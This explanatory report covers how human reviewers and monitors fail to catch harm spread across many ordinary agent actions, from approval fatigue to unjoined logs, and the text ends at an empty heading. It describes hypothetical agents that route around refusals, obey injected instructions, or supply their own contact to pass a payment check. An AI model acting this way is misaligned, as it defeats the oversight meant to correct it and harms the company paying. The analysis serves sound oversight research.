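# Why human reviewers miss harm that an AI agent spreads over time and across services

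## What a reviewer of agent activity has to find

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with limited supervision. An agent can draft an email, send it, read the reply and update the customer's file, whereas a chatbot only writes the draft. Programmers took up agents first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about a million tool uses by the AI developer's customers. Software engineering made up nearly half of them, while customer service, sales and finance each made up a few per cent at most.

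Agents make mistakes, and people can misuse or hijack them, so the organisations that deploy them generally expect a human reviewer to notice when something goes wrong. The reviewer might approve actions, watch them, read about them afterwards or investigate them. A monitor, which is an automated system and frequently an AI model itself, often helps by scoring agent activity and raising alerts. Much of the difficulty is the volume of activity. But even a reviewer with time to read every record could miss harm such as a theft carried out through individually ordinary actions, because the evidence may not be in any one record.

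### How agents act and what record remains

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model combined with "scaffolding" software that gives the model its tools. The two work in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then produces either text or a request to use a tool. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next.

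An action is a single step the agent takes, such as sending a message, editing a file or running a command. Each action takes place in a service, a separate system with its own accounts and logs, such as email, a code repository or a payment system. An agent may use several services within a minute, and each service logs only the actions taken in it.

A trace, or transcript, is the ordered record of one run. It contains the actions, their results and any reasoning the model wrote down. Traces get long quickly. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it a single trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

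Many users read the agent's own closing summary instead of the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of several thousand real coding sessions and found that a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. The model also writes the summary itself, while the scaffolding records the log as the actions happen, so a reviewer who relies on the summary is relying on the system under review.

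### When a person can look

A person can review an agent's work before an action, during the run, after the run, or in an investigation prompted by harm already discovered. There is little research on what people actually do at these points. In the most detailed study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. The study, based on interviews from July and August 2025, found four forms of oversight.

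In *a priori control*, the developer configures what the agent may do before the task starts, for instance by listing things it must never delete. In *co-planning*, the developer and agent draft a plan together and break the job into pieces small enough to test. In *real-time monitoring*, the developer watches the action log or the agent's reasoning while it works, and stops it if necessary. In *post hoc review*, the developer checks and corrects the output after the agent has finished.

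The developers talked most about post hoc review. They rarely monitored the agent in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because participants delegated small tasks that finished quickly, so a glance during the run, or none, seemed enough. This is a concern for longer runs, because a developer who skips monitoring can still read the finished code, but three weeks of office work leaves no single finished product to review.

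Twelve of the study's 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviewers also asked specifically what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the scheme is so neat. The study supports the vocabulary better than any estimate of how common each practice is.

Approving single actions fits more than one category in the scheme, since someone sets the rule in advance and then answers the prompts during the run. NIST lists approvals for consequential actions among the human controls on agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that people who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily approve its actions carefully. For an office agent, careful approval matters more than careful code review, because most of what the agent produces is actions.

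In all four forms, the developers were checking work they had commissioned, not investigating the cause of a loss. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacle an outside investigator faces. The service that suffers the harm can see the agent's actions but cannot tell which model session or account produced them, while the company that hosts the model can see the session and account but not what the agent did in the outside world.

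### Harm that no single record shows

Distributed harm is visible only when someone considers several actions together, because each action is ordinary on its own. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test for agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives a clear example. A colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C. The client record, on a different page, shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. The request is legitimate, both pages are accurate, and nobody is hiding anything.

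They also state the condition formally. Write I for the instruction, o₁ to oₙ for the screens the agent sees, and harm(·) for a careful reader's judgement that going ahead would hurt the person concerned. Then:

harm(I) = false, and harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, yet harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

Zhou and colleagues designed this to test agents, but they checked the condition on people too. Annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful versions of the tasks and 3 of 144 from the harmless versions, so their flags did not help tell the two apart. When annotators judged whole tasks, they declined to carry out the harmful version as asked in all 144 judgements. They had the knowledge and attention to recognise the harm, but could not do so from one page without the other. The sample is small and the tasks take ten to twelve steps at their shortest, so the results don't show how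 people would do if the two pages were a week apart.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, calls what the reviewer has to find a witness. Given a collection R of traces and a rule φ written in ordinary language, a witness is a subset W of R whose combined evidence shows a breach of φ. If W has one member, a reviewer with enough time will find it by reading the traces one at a time. The term *witness set* fits the hard case, |W| > 1, in which a group of records together proves a violation that no single record proves.

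Their example is a ransomware attack. In one conversation, a user asks a model for a script that encrypts all files and saves the key. In another, the user asks for a web page that tells the reader to send one bitcoin. Hundreds of requests about login pages and maintenance notices surround these two. The same definition applies when the members of W are single actions inside one long run, though finding W is a search problem with its own mathematics.

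### A supplier payment in four steps

In a hypothetical case, a company gives an office agent access to its supplier directory, email, invoice archive and payment system. The agent takes 12,000 logged actions in 21 days, and the reviewer has to find the four that matter.

| Day | Service | What the agent does | Why it looks routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Supplier directory | Changes a supplier's contact email address | Suppliers change staff and addresses all the time |
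| 9 | Email | Accepts new bank details for the supplier, "confirmed" from the contact address on file | Company policy asks for exactly this confirmation |
| 16 | Invoice archive | Files the supplier's invoice | The invoice matches a real order |
| 19 | Payment system | Releases the payment | The invoice is on file and the amount is normal |

The confirmation of the bank details was supposed to come from someone independent. The proof is that it came from a contact the agent had created, at an address the agent itself had entered earlier.

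Suppose the company's rule is that no payment goes to new bank details unless the supplier confirms them through a contact the agent did not supply. All four records then belong to the witness set. A reviewer who didn't see the directory entry would think the confirmation was sound, and one who didn't see the email would take the change of address for clerical work. The payment record carries only an invoice number, so the reviewer needs the invoice to link the payment to the supplier. The payment record is needed too, because the agent has not broken the rule until the payment goes out. The two most important entries are seven days apart in different services.

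Frauds like this are common even without an agent. The FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, lists losses of $3 billion in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals use or imitate a trusted email account to redirect money. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes how an Australian construction firm paid a AU$900,000 invoice in 2024 that came from its supplier's genuine address. Criminals had compromised the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money. The usual defences, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, include validating suppliers before adding them to the records, involving a second person in payments, and checking suspicious requests over a separate channel. In the invented case, the company had a separate channel, but the agent had supplied it.

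Rating actions one at a time would not help much either. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible. It acknowledged that for most customers' agents it could not reconstruct the longer sequence and had to analyse each action in isolation. Of the four entries in the table, only the payment is hard to undo, so a reviewer who looked only at irreversible actions would see the last step of the fraud and none of the evidence for it.

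### Three sources of the same four entries

Nothing in the table shows who wanted the money moved. Three quite different stories fit it.

A dishonest employee can split a harmful request into parts that look harmless, such as updating an address today and processing a change of bank details next week. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call this a decomposition attack, which they define as a series of sub-requests that together accomplish a harmful aim although none does so individually. The harmful cases they worked with split the aim into three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven.

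In another case, the employee is honest and an outsider misleads the agent. An email posing as a note from the supplier contains text telling the agent to update the contact address, and the agent obeys as if its user had asked. This is called prompt injection, and Journal of Accountancy warns that agents that handle purchasing and payments may be vulnerable to it.

In other cases, no person intends any harm, and the agent pursues an unwanted goal of its own. An agent told to clear a backlog of invoices might enter an address that it can answer from itself, to get past the check. Chocron and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. "Goal" here means only that the behaviour steers towards an outcome nobody asked for, whether or not the agent has an inner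 life. *AM-Bench* (2026), a taxonomy of such behaviour, borrows the fraud triangle from the study of embezzlers. According to this model, fraud needs a pressure, an opportunity and a rationalisation. For the invoice agent, the backlog is the pressure and write access to the directory is the opportunity.

These categories do not cover every case. The spa booking resulted from a failure to connect two facts, without an attacker or a stray goal. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) puts harm from an agent's internal limitations, such as faulty reasoning, in a separate class.

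Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor's task is to catch the agent doing something dangerous, wherever the danger began, and their results mostly support this. They scored automated monitors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless traces. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on injected instructions, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on injected instructions. The traces were largely simulated and the monitors were automated, so the figures do not transfer to human reviewers. Where the danger began matters a great deal, however, when someone has to explain the payment, and the records that could show it are not among the four in the table. Those records are the employee's requests, the text of the forged email and the agent's reasoning.

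### Counting hits and misses

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that a reviewer or monitor flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The *base rate* is the share of all reviewed activity that is harmful, whether or not anyone flags it.

Tests tend to use an unrealistically high base rate of harm on purpose. Half of the traces in the main split-request set that Pramod and colleagues built are harmful, since a test with one harmful trace in ten thousand would be useless for comparing monitors. They therefore report the detection rate at a false positive rate below 10% and avoid a common summary score that shifts with the base rate. Precision, which determines how much of a reviewer's reading is wasted on false alarms, also shifts with the base rate.

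All four rates also depend on what counts as a case. If the company in the example labels each action by whether it is harmful in itself, the base rate is arguably zero, and a monitor that passed all 12,000 actions would have made no mistake. Stein and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each trace on how likely it is to belong to at least one witness set. Applying that criterion to single actions gives a base rate of 4 in 12,000, or one in 3,000. A reviewer who flags only the payment then has a detection rate of 25% but no proof of harm.

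## Approving actions one at a time and staying alert

Many agents pause before consequential actions, such as payments, until a person allows or refuses them. The reviewer can stop each action but sees them one at a time, which is how harm spread across many actions goes unnoticed.

### What an approval prompt contains

An approval prompt interrupts the loop between the model and its scaffolding. Before running a tool the model has requested, the scaffolding checks the request against a set of rules, which can allow the action, block it, or send it to a person. If it goes to a person, the prompt displays the request, usually with buttons to allow it once, allow all similar requests from then on, or deny it. If the person denies it, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and continues from there.

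An agent can respond to a refusal by trying another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who refused several requests from a coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking and kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

Products also differ in when they require approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and accessed Gmail without a prompt. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without it, for instance to create an email draft. The absence of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the agent did nothing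 important.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, and a few give no context at all. Even a short, readable command can hide its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that paper examined. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

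A better prompt could explain what the command does, but it would usually still leave out the agent's earlier actions, what it has done in other services, and what the action will make possible later. Software can retrieve the earlier actions if someone has kept and joined the records, but it cannot retrieve actions that have not happened yet.

### Four prompts for one payment

Suppose the office agent in the supplier example needs approval for each of its four acts, and the reviewer reads every prompt carefully.

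On day 2, the prompt shows the supplier's name, the old contact address and the new one. The reviewer can check that the supplier exists and that the address looks plausible. The company's rule about bank details doesn't apply, since nobody has mentioned any. Even a complete history of the agent's work would not help, because the records that make this change suspicious won't exist for at least another week.

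On day 9, the agent requests permission to accept new bank details. The prompt includes the supplier's confirmation email, so the reviewer compares the sender with the contact address on file, and they match. The reviewer has followed company policy and still reached the wrong answer. They would have needed to know who entered that address to get it right, and only the directory's log shows that, not the email.

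The day 16 prompt is to file an invoice for a real order, and it would be strange to refuse. The day 19 prompt shows the correct amount, supplier and invoice number. By then the history contains the whole witness set, but the prompt shows only its last member. A reviewer might remember the change of address, but if the agent works at an even pace, it has taken about 9,700 actions since then, and a colleague may have approved the change.

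Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call a breach of this kind a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, which is evident from the proposed action. In slightly simplified notation, let P be the user's policy, S the recorded state after everything so far, and a the proposed action. The correct verdict is then a function of all three:

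V(P, S, a) = allowed, violation or unknown.

A conventional prompt shows only the action a. If the supplier's account manager had entered the new address, the day 19 prompt could be word for word the same, and approving it would be right. Even a careful reviewer cannot tell the two cases apart from a alone. The "unknown" verdict is for cases where the record is incomplete, which would be common in an office whose directory and email keep separate logs.

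### How much a fuller prompt helps

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or denied twelve proposed actions, half of which broke the user's stated policy. Each person used one of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool request, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth presented the same facts as the log in one statement of what the action would do, with links to the supporting entries.

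| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact request | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, joined | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. It is less certain that joining the facts helped, because after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two interfaces could plausibly be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either interface. These numbers are small, but such chains are the cases most like the supplier payment.

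The test conditions also favored the reviewers. No task ran longer than twelve steps, a session lasted about 20 minutes, and the full log showed everything needed to spot the violation. People still approved about a third of the unsafe actions. At the median time per action with the full log, reviewing all 12,000 actions in the supplier example would take around 129 hours, which is more than a full-time job for the three weeks the agent runs. A sensible company wouldn't send every action to a person, but then someone has to decide which ones to send, and only one of the four looks consequential.

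### How people use prompts in practice

The best figures on everyday use come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. When the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

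A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. The number of people who choose to see fewer prompts is more informative. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

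Experienced users also review fewer actions one at a time. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, covering late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that newer users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That seems right for coding, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Catching a harmful action isn't among the five most common reasons listed.

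People's own accounts are similar. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. That is a reasonable way to divide their attention, but none of the four requests in the example is unexpected in an office that pays suppliers all month.

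To measure how often people approve actions they shouldn't, researchers have to plant requests whose correct answer they know. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline usually called approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval in its own product. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command whose danger was visible in the prompt.

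Anthropic's replacement is a classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same commands. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, so many users now see an approval prompt only when the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that this is better than constant confirmation but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17% of them.

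According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the results the tools return, so that hostile text in a web page or email can't influence it. It therefore can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. A classifier built this way would also have to judge the day 9 request without the email confirming the supplier's bank details, because that email would be a tool result.

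The best evidence from outside software is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these seven, and spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. The rate varied a lot with the request. For example, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, while 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Some people probably approved actions because they wanted the help, even though they hadn't asked for it.

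Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that reached them. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, including this one, which blocked the least. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, similarly found that participants could describe letting their oversight slip but didn't necessarily notice it happening. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that an approval step works.

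### Meeting a problem and stopping it

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants, who supervised agents operating live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved.

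The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening when such an action was visible. A company that measured only how often things went wrong could credit more vigilant reviewers for an improvement that came mostly from agents taking fewer problematic actions.

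In interviews, participants' accounts suggested that a stop button was not enough. Chen and colleagues found that intervention also depended on whether people recognised that a risky moment called for judgement. The supplier payment has no such moment, so the result probably understates how hard distributed harm is to catch, though the study did not test that. Plans would also help less here, because a plan for three weeks of office work might include "keep supplier records up to date", which a reviewer could reasonably approve.

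### Watching for hours

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more echoes as their watch went on. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the others. Most of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, happened early.

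See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) combined 42 later studies and found that the decline varied with the type of task and how quickly events arrived. Researchers also disagree about what declines. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that the usual measures can mistake a growing reluctance to respond for a loss of ability to tell signals from noise. The two problems have different remedies, because a reminder or a reward might help a reviewer who is reluctant to respond.

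The nearest experiment to agent review is *Cyber Vigilance* (2014), in which Sawyer and colleagues had people monitor simulated network traffic for 40 minutes. Detection fell over time, and it was worse when attacks were rarer or events came faster. We can reasonably expect the same of someone watching an agent's action log scroll past. Approval prompts are different because the agent waits and the person can take as long as they like. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers looks like a vigilance decrement, but it could equally be habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus the more often they see it. Nobody watches an agent continuously for three weeks, so applying Mackworth's curve to short checks spread over 21 days would be guesswork.

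### Looking for something rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. The tools were no harder to see, but people stopped searching sooner and more readily concluded that nothing was there, which is sensible when the answer is nearly always no.

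Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggested that many of the misses came from pressing "no" out of habit. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that with simulated luggage X-rays, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. It also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When six radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

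Rare items are easier to miss in text too. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%. Extending this finding from emails to approval prompts is a fairly small step, and dangerous actions probably make up less than 1% of real agent work. Only 0.3% of the coding actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed matched a pattern for irreversible commands, and most of those were presumably legitimate.

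Unsafe actions were common in two of the approval experiments. They made up half of the proposals that Hossain and colleagues showed people, and more than a third of Yan's actions if overreach counts as unsafe. Participants who had to decide on every request stopped between 45% and 76% of the bad ones, depending on the interface. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones, stopped it 13.6% of the time. The people, tasks and stakes differed too much to attribute the whole gap to rarity, but the low-prevalence effect predicts a gap in this direction. A company's reviewers will probably do worse at work than in a test full of attacks.

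The comparison is weaker for distributed harm because the tool and the tumour were visible in the images being searched. In the supplier example, a reviewer could find nothing wrong with the day 2 prompt, however long they studied it. The low-prevalence effect therefore adds to the problem of missing evidence but doesn't explain it. The experiments also don't give a miss rate for a base rate of one in 3,000, which is well below the rates that Wolfe and colleagues tested in the laboratory.

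### Relying on an automated check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some with an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to signal an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

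In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. People were most likely to stop checking an automated system when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do for a developer who gets a permission prompt while working on something else.

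The size of the effect varies widely. A systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), mostly of software that advises doctors, found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. Reading an agent's log is more like a doctor reading a case file than a student watching dials, so this smaller figure may be the better guide.

In agent review, the obvious danger is that a busy person will tend to take a lack of alerts from a monitor as a sign that all is well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the wider problem as an irony of automation, in which more capable systems leave people less prepared for the rare cases when they are most needed. This seems likely to apply to agents, although the experiments above didn't involve them.

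In the supplier example, the directory is also an automated aid, though a less obvious one. The students in the flight simulator could have caught their aid's mistakes by looking at the gauges in front of them, but the reviewer on day 9 has no independent source to compare with the directory, because the agent wrote the record that the check relies on.

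## Joining the logs of several services

On day 9, the reviewer could have found out who entered the supplier's contact address by opening the directory's change log. But that log is in a different system from the email, with different field names and possibly a different name for the agent. A join, a term from databases, matches records from separate systems by a value they share. Without a join, a reviewer sees activity in four services but can't see that the same agent was behind it.

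### What services record

A business service keeps an audit log for its own purposes. An entry typically gives the time, account, type of action, item affected and outcome, but the details vary a lot between services. An email system logs senders, recipients and times, but keeps the text in the mailbox. A code repository stores every change in full, but whoever makes the change can usually choose the author name attached to it. A payment system records precise amounts and bank accounts, but little more than a reference number to explain why the money was due.

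To see one agent's work as a single sequence, a reviewer needs every service to record the same identifier for the agent. The services must also share an identifier for each run or task, since an agent may work on several at once. Their clocks must agree well enough to put entries in order. Each entry must include the content of the action as well as its type (for example, the new address as well as the fact that an address was updated), and every service must keep its entries until someone reviews them.

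Software engineers already pass identifiers between services using a method called distributed tracing. The first program to handle a request gives it a trace identifier and attaches this to any message it sends on. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that does this for teams of agents. The sender puts the identifier in the message, and the receiver restores it and records how the two events are related. Each timed step is called a "span", and most spans include a reference to the span that started them, so software can rebuild the whole tree of steps. A trace in this sense follows only one request, and a long agent run can produce thousands of traces.

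### Following the supplier payment

Suppose the office agent and an accounts clerk both use an account called "accounts-office". The two logs might contain the following.

| Field | Directory log, day 2 | Payment log, day 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14 | 15:32 |
| Account | accounts-office | accounts-office |
| Action | Update contact | Release payment |
| Item | Supplier 4471 | Payment 90218 |
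| Content | Old and new email address | Amount, bank account, invoice number |
| Agent | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Run or task | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The two entries share only the account name, which also appears on everything else the accounts office did that month. A patient reviewer can still connect them by using the payment's invoice number to find the invoice, and the supplier number on the invoice to find the change of address. The new address matches the sender of the email that confirmed the bank details.

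Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, automate this kind of matching within an agent's trace. Their software links an earlier result eⱼ to a later action aᵢ when the action's inputs mention something that identifies the result, such as a filename or web address:

eⱼ → aᵢ if K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(aᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i,

where K(eⱼ) is the set of identifying strings in the result and refs(aᵢ) is the set of references in the action's inputs. The work is preliminary. The team has marked 234 true links by hand in ten traces to check the method against, and has not finished the evaluation.

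Even with all four records connected, the reviewer cannot prove a violation, because the company's rule depends on whether the agent supplied the contact. The directory log shows only that "accounts-office" supplied it, which could mean the agent or the clerk. The directory log would need to record which of them made the entry. The payment log has the same gap, but it matters less because the rule doesn't depend on who released the money.

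Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, state this as a general result. Let π be a rule that software can check, and L the record. If π depends on a field that is absent from every relevant entry, then

π(L) = ⊥,

meaning that the record cannot settle whether anyone broke the rule. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, but it gives a company a useful exercise, which is to write down its rules and check that some log contains every field they need.

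The agent's trace could fill this gap. The scaffolding would have recorded a request to update supplier 4471 on day 2, and the reviewer could match it to the directory entry by supplier, address and time. This works only if the company runs the scaffolding itself and keeps the trace.

### Which task an action belonged to

A reviewer who knows which agent acted can apply the company's rule, but can't yet explain the payment. To explain it, the reviewer would want to know whether the agent changed the address during a requested cleanup of supplier records or while clearing overdue invoices.

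Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that ordinary logs cannot show which events belong to the same task. In one of their examples, an agent working for one user reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to Slack and writes a report, all within a short time. Grouping the five events by time gives one task, grouping by service gives two, and grouping by trace identifier gives five. If there were two tasks, the events could be divided between them in 30 ways, with at least one event in each, and the logs could not rule out any of these.

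The proof is short. Let E be the events, C the recorded links of cause and effect between them, and A their attributes, such as time and account. Let M and M′ be two different assignments of events to tasks. Since the logs contain no field for the assignment,

logs(E, C, A, M) = (E, C, A) = logs(E, C, A, M′).

The same logs fit both assignments, so nobody can tell for certain from the logs which one is right. But someone who read the draft summary and the report would probably guess that they belonged together.

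Mishra and Sharad also tested simple ways of grouping events in simulated office work. Grouping by trace identifier recovered a median of 6% of a task's events when the agent worked in several services in parallel, and 4% when it often retried. It recovered all of them in a third workflow, where each task happened to produce one connected trace. They chose the settings to provoke failures, so these figures are not estimates for a typical company. Grouping events that were close in time recovered far more, but it can also pull in events from other tasks, and the recovery figures don't reflect this error. The longest window they tried was two minutes, far shorter than the week between the first two entries in the supplier example.

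### Accounts that hide the agent

People often let an agent use their own login because it is the quickest way to get the agent working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on public comments, describes this as a common pattern and warns that sharing a login this way makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account creates the same problem. So does a long-lived API key, a kind of password for software, because any program that obtains the key can use it.

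The resulting log looks complete, since every action has a name next to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for actions that carry a valid credential but can't be traced to a task a person authorised. It describes them as more dangerous than actions with no credential, because they pass every formal check. A reviewer might notice an employee updating records at 3 a.m., working while on holiday or making forty changes in a minute. An agent that works at a moderate pace during office hours gives no such sign. With a shared account, the problem usually appears when someone asks who made a particular change and nobody knows.

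*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would have every log entry list the whole chain from the person through each agent to the tool. In the supplier example, a reviewer could then tell from the directory log which changes the clerk made and which the agent made on the clerk's behalf.

### Identifiers lost between services and sub-agents

Distributed tracing works only if every program on the route passes the identifier on. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a tool without tracing software leaves no span, and that a span may record what a program declared it was doing instead of what happened on the computer. When an identifier is lost, the logs show a request that leaves one service and never arrives, or an entry in another service that nothing seems to have caused. A person working by hand also produces entries with no agent identifier, so Mishra and Sharad would have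 software mark such entries explicitly as "unbound".

Agents can also split a job among sub-agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working system in which five agents each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. If the logs don't record the hand-overs between agents, the reviewer sees several short runs that each look complete. A session identifier doesn't solve this, because each sub-agent or retry may start a new session, and the identifier doesn't show which session started which.

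In the supplier example, this could give the reviewer a wrong answer instead of no answer. Suppose the main agent accepted the bank details and had a sub-agent supply the contact by updating the directory, and each had its own identifier. A reviewer who checked whether the same agent had done both would find that it hadn't, and would clear the payment. The log needs to record that the main agent started the sub-agent.

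Clock errors are easier to spot, because they put effects before causes, such as a reply logged earlier than the message it answers. A difference of exactly an hour or several usually means that two services use different time zones. Small errors don't matter for entries a week apart, but they do when a reviewer matches a directory entry to the agent's trace. The agent acts every two and a half minutes on average, so a clock five minutes fast could lead the reviewer to the wrong action.

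### Entries without content

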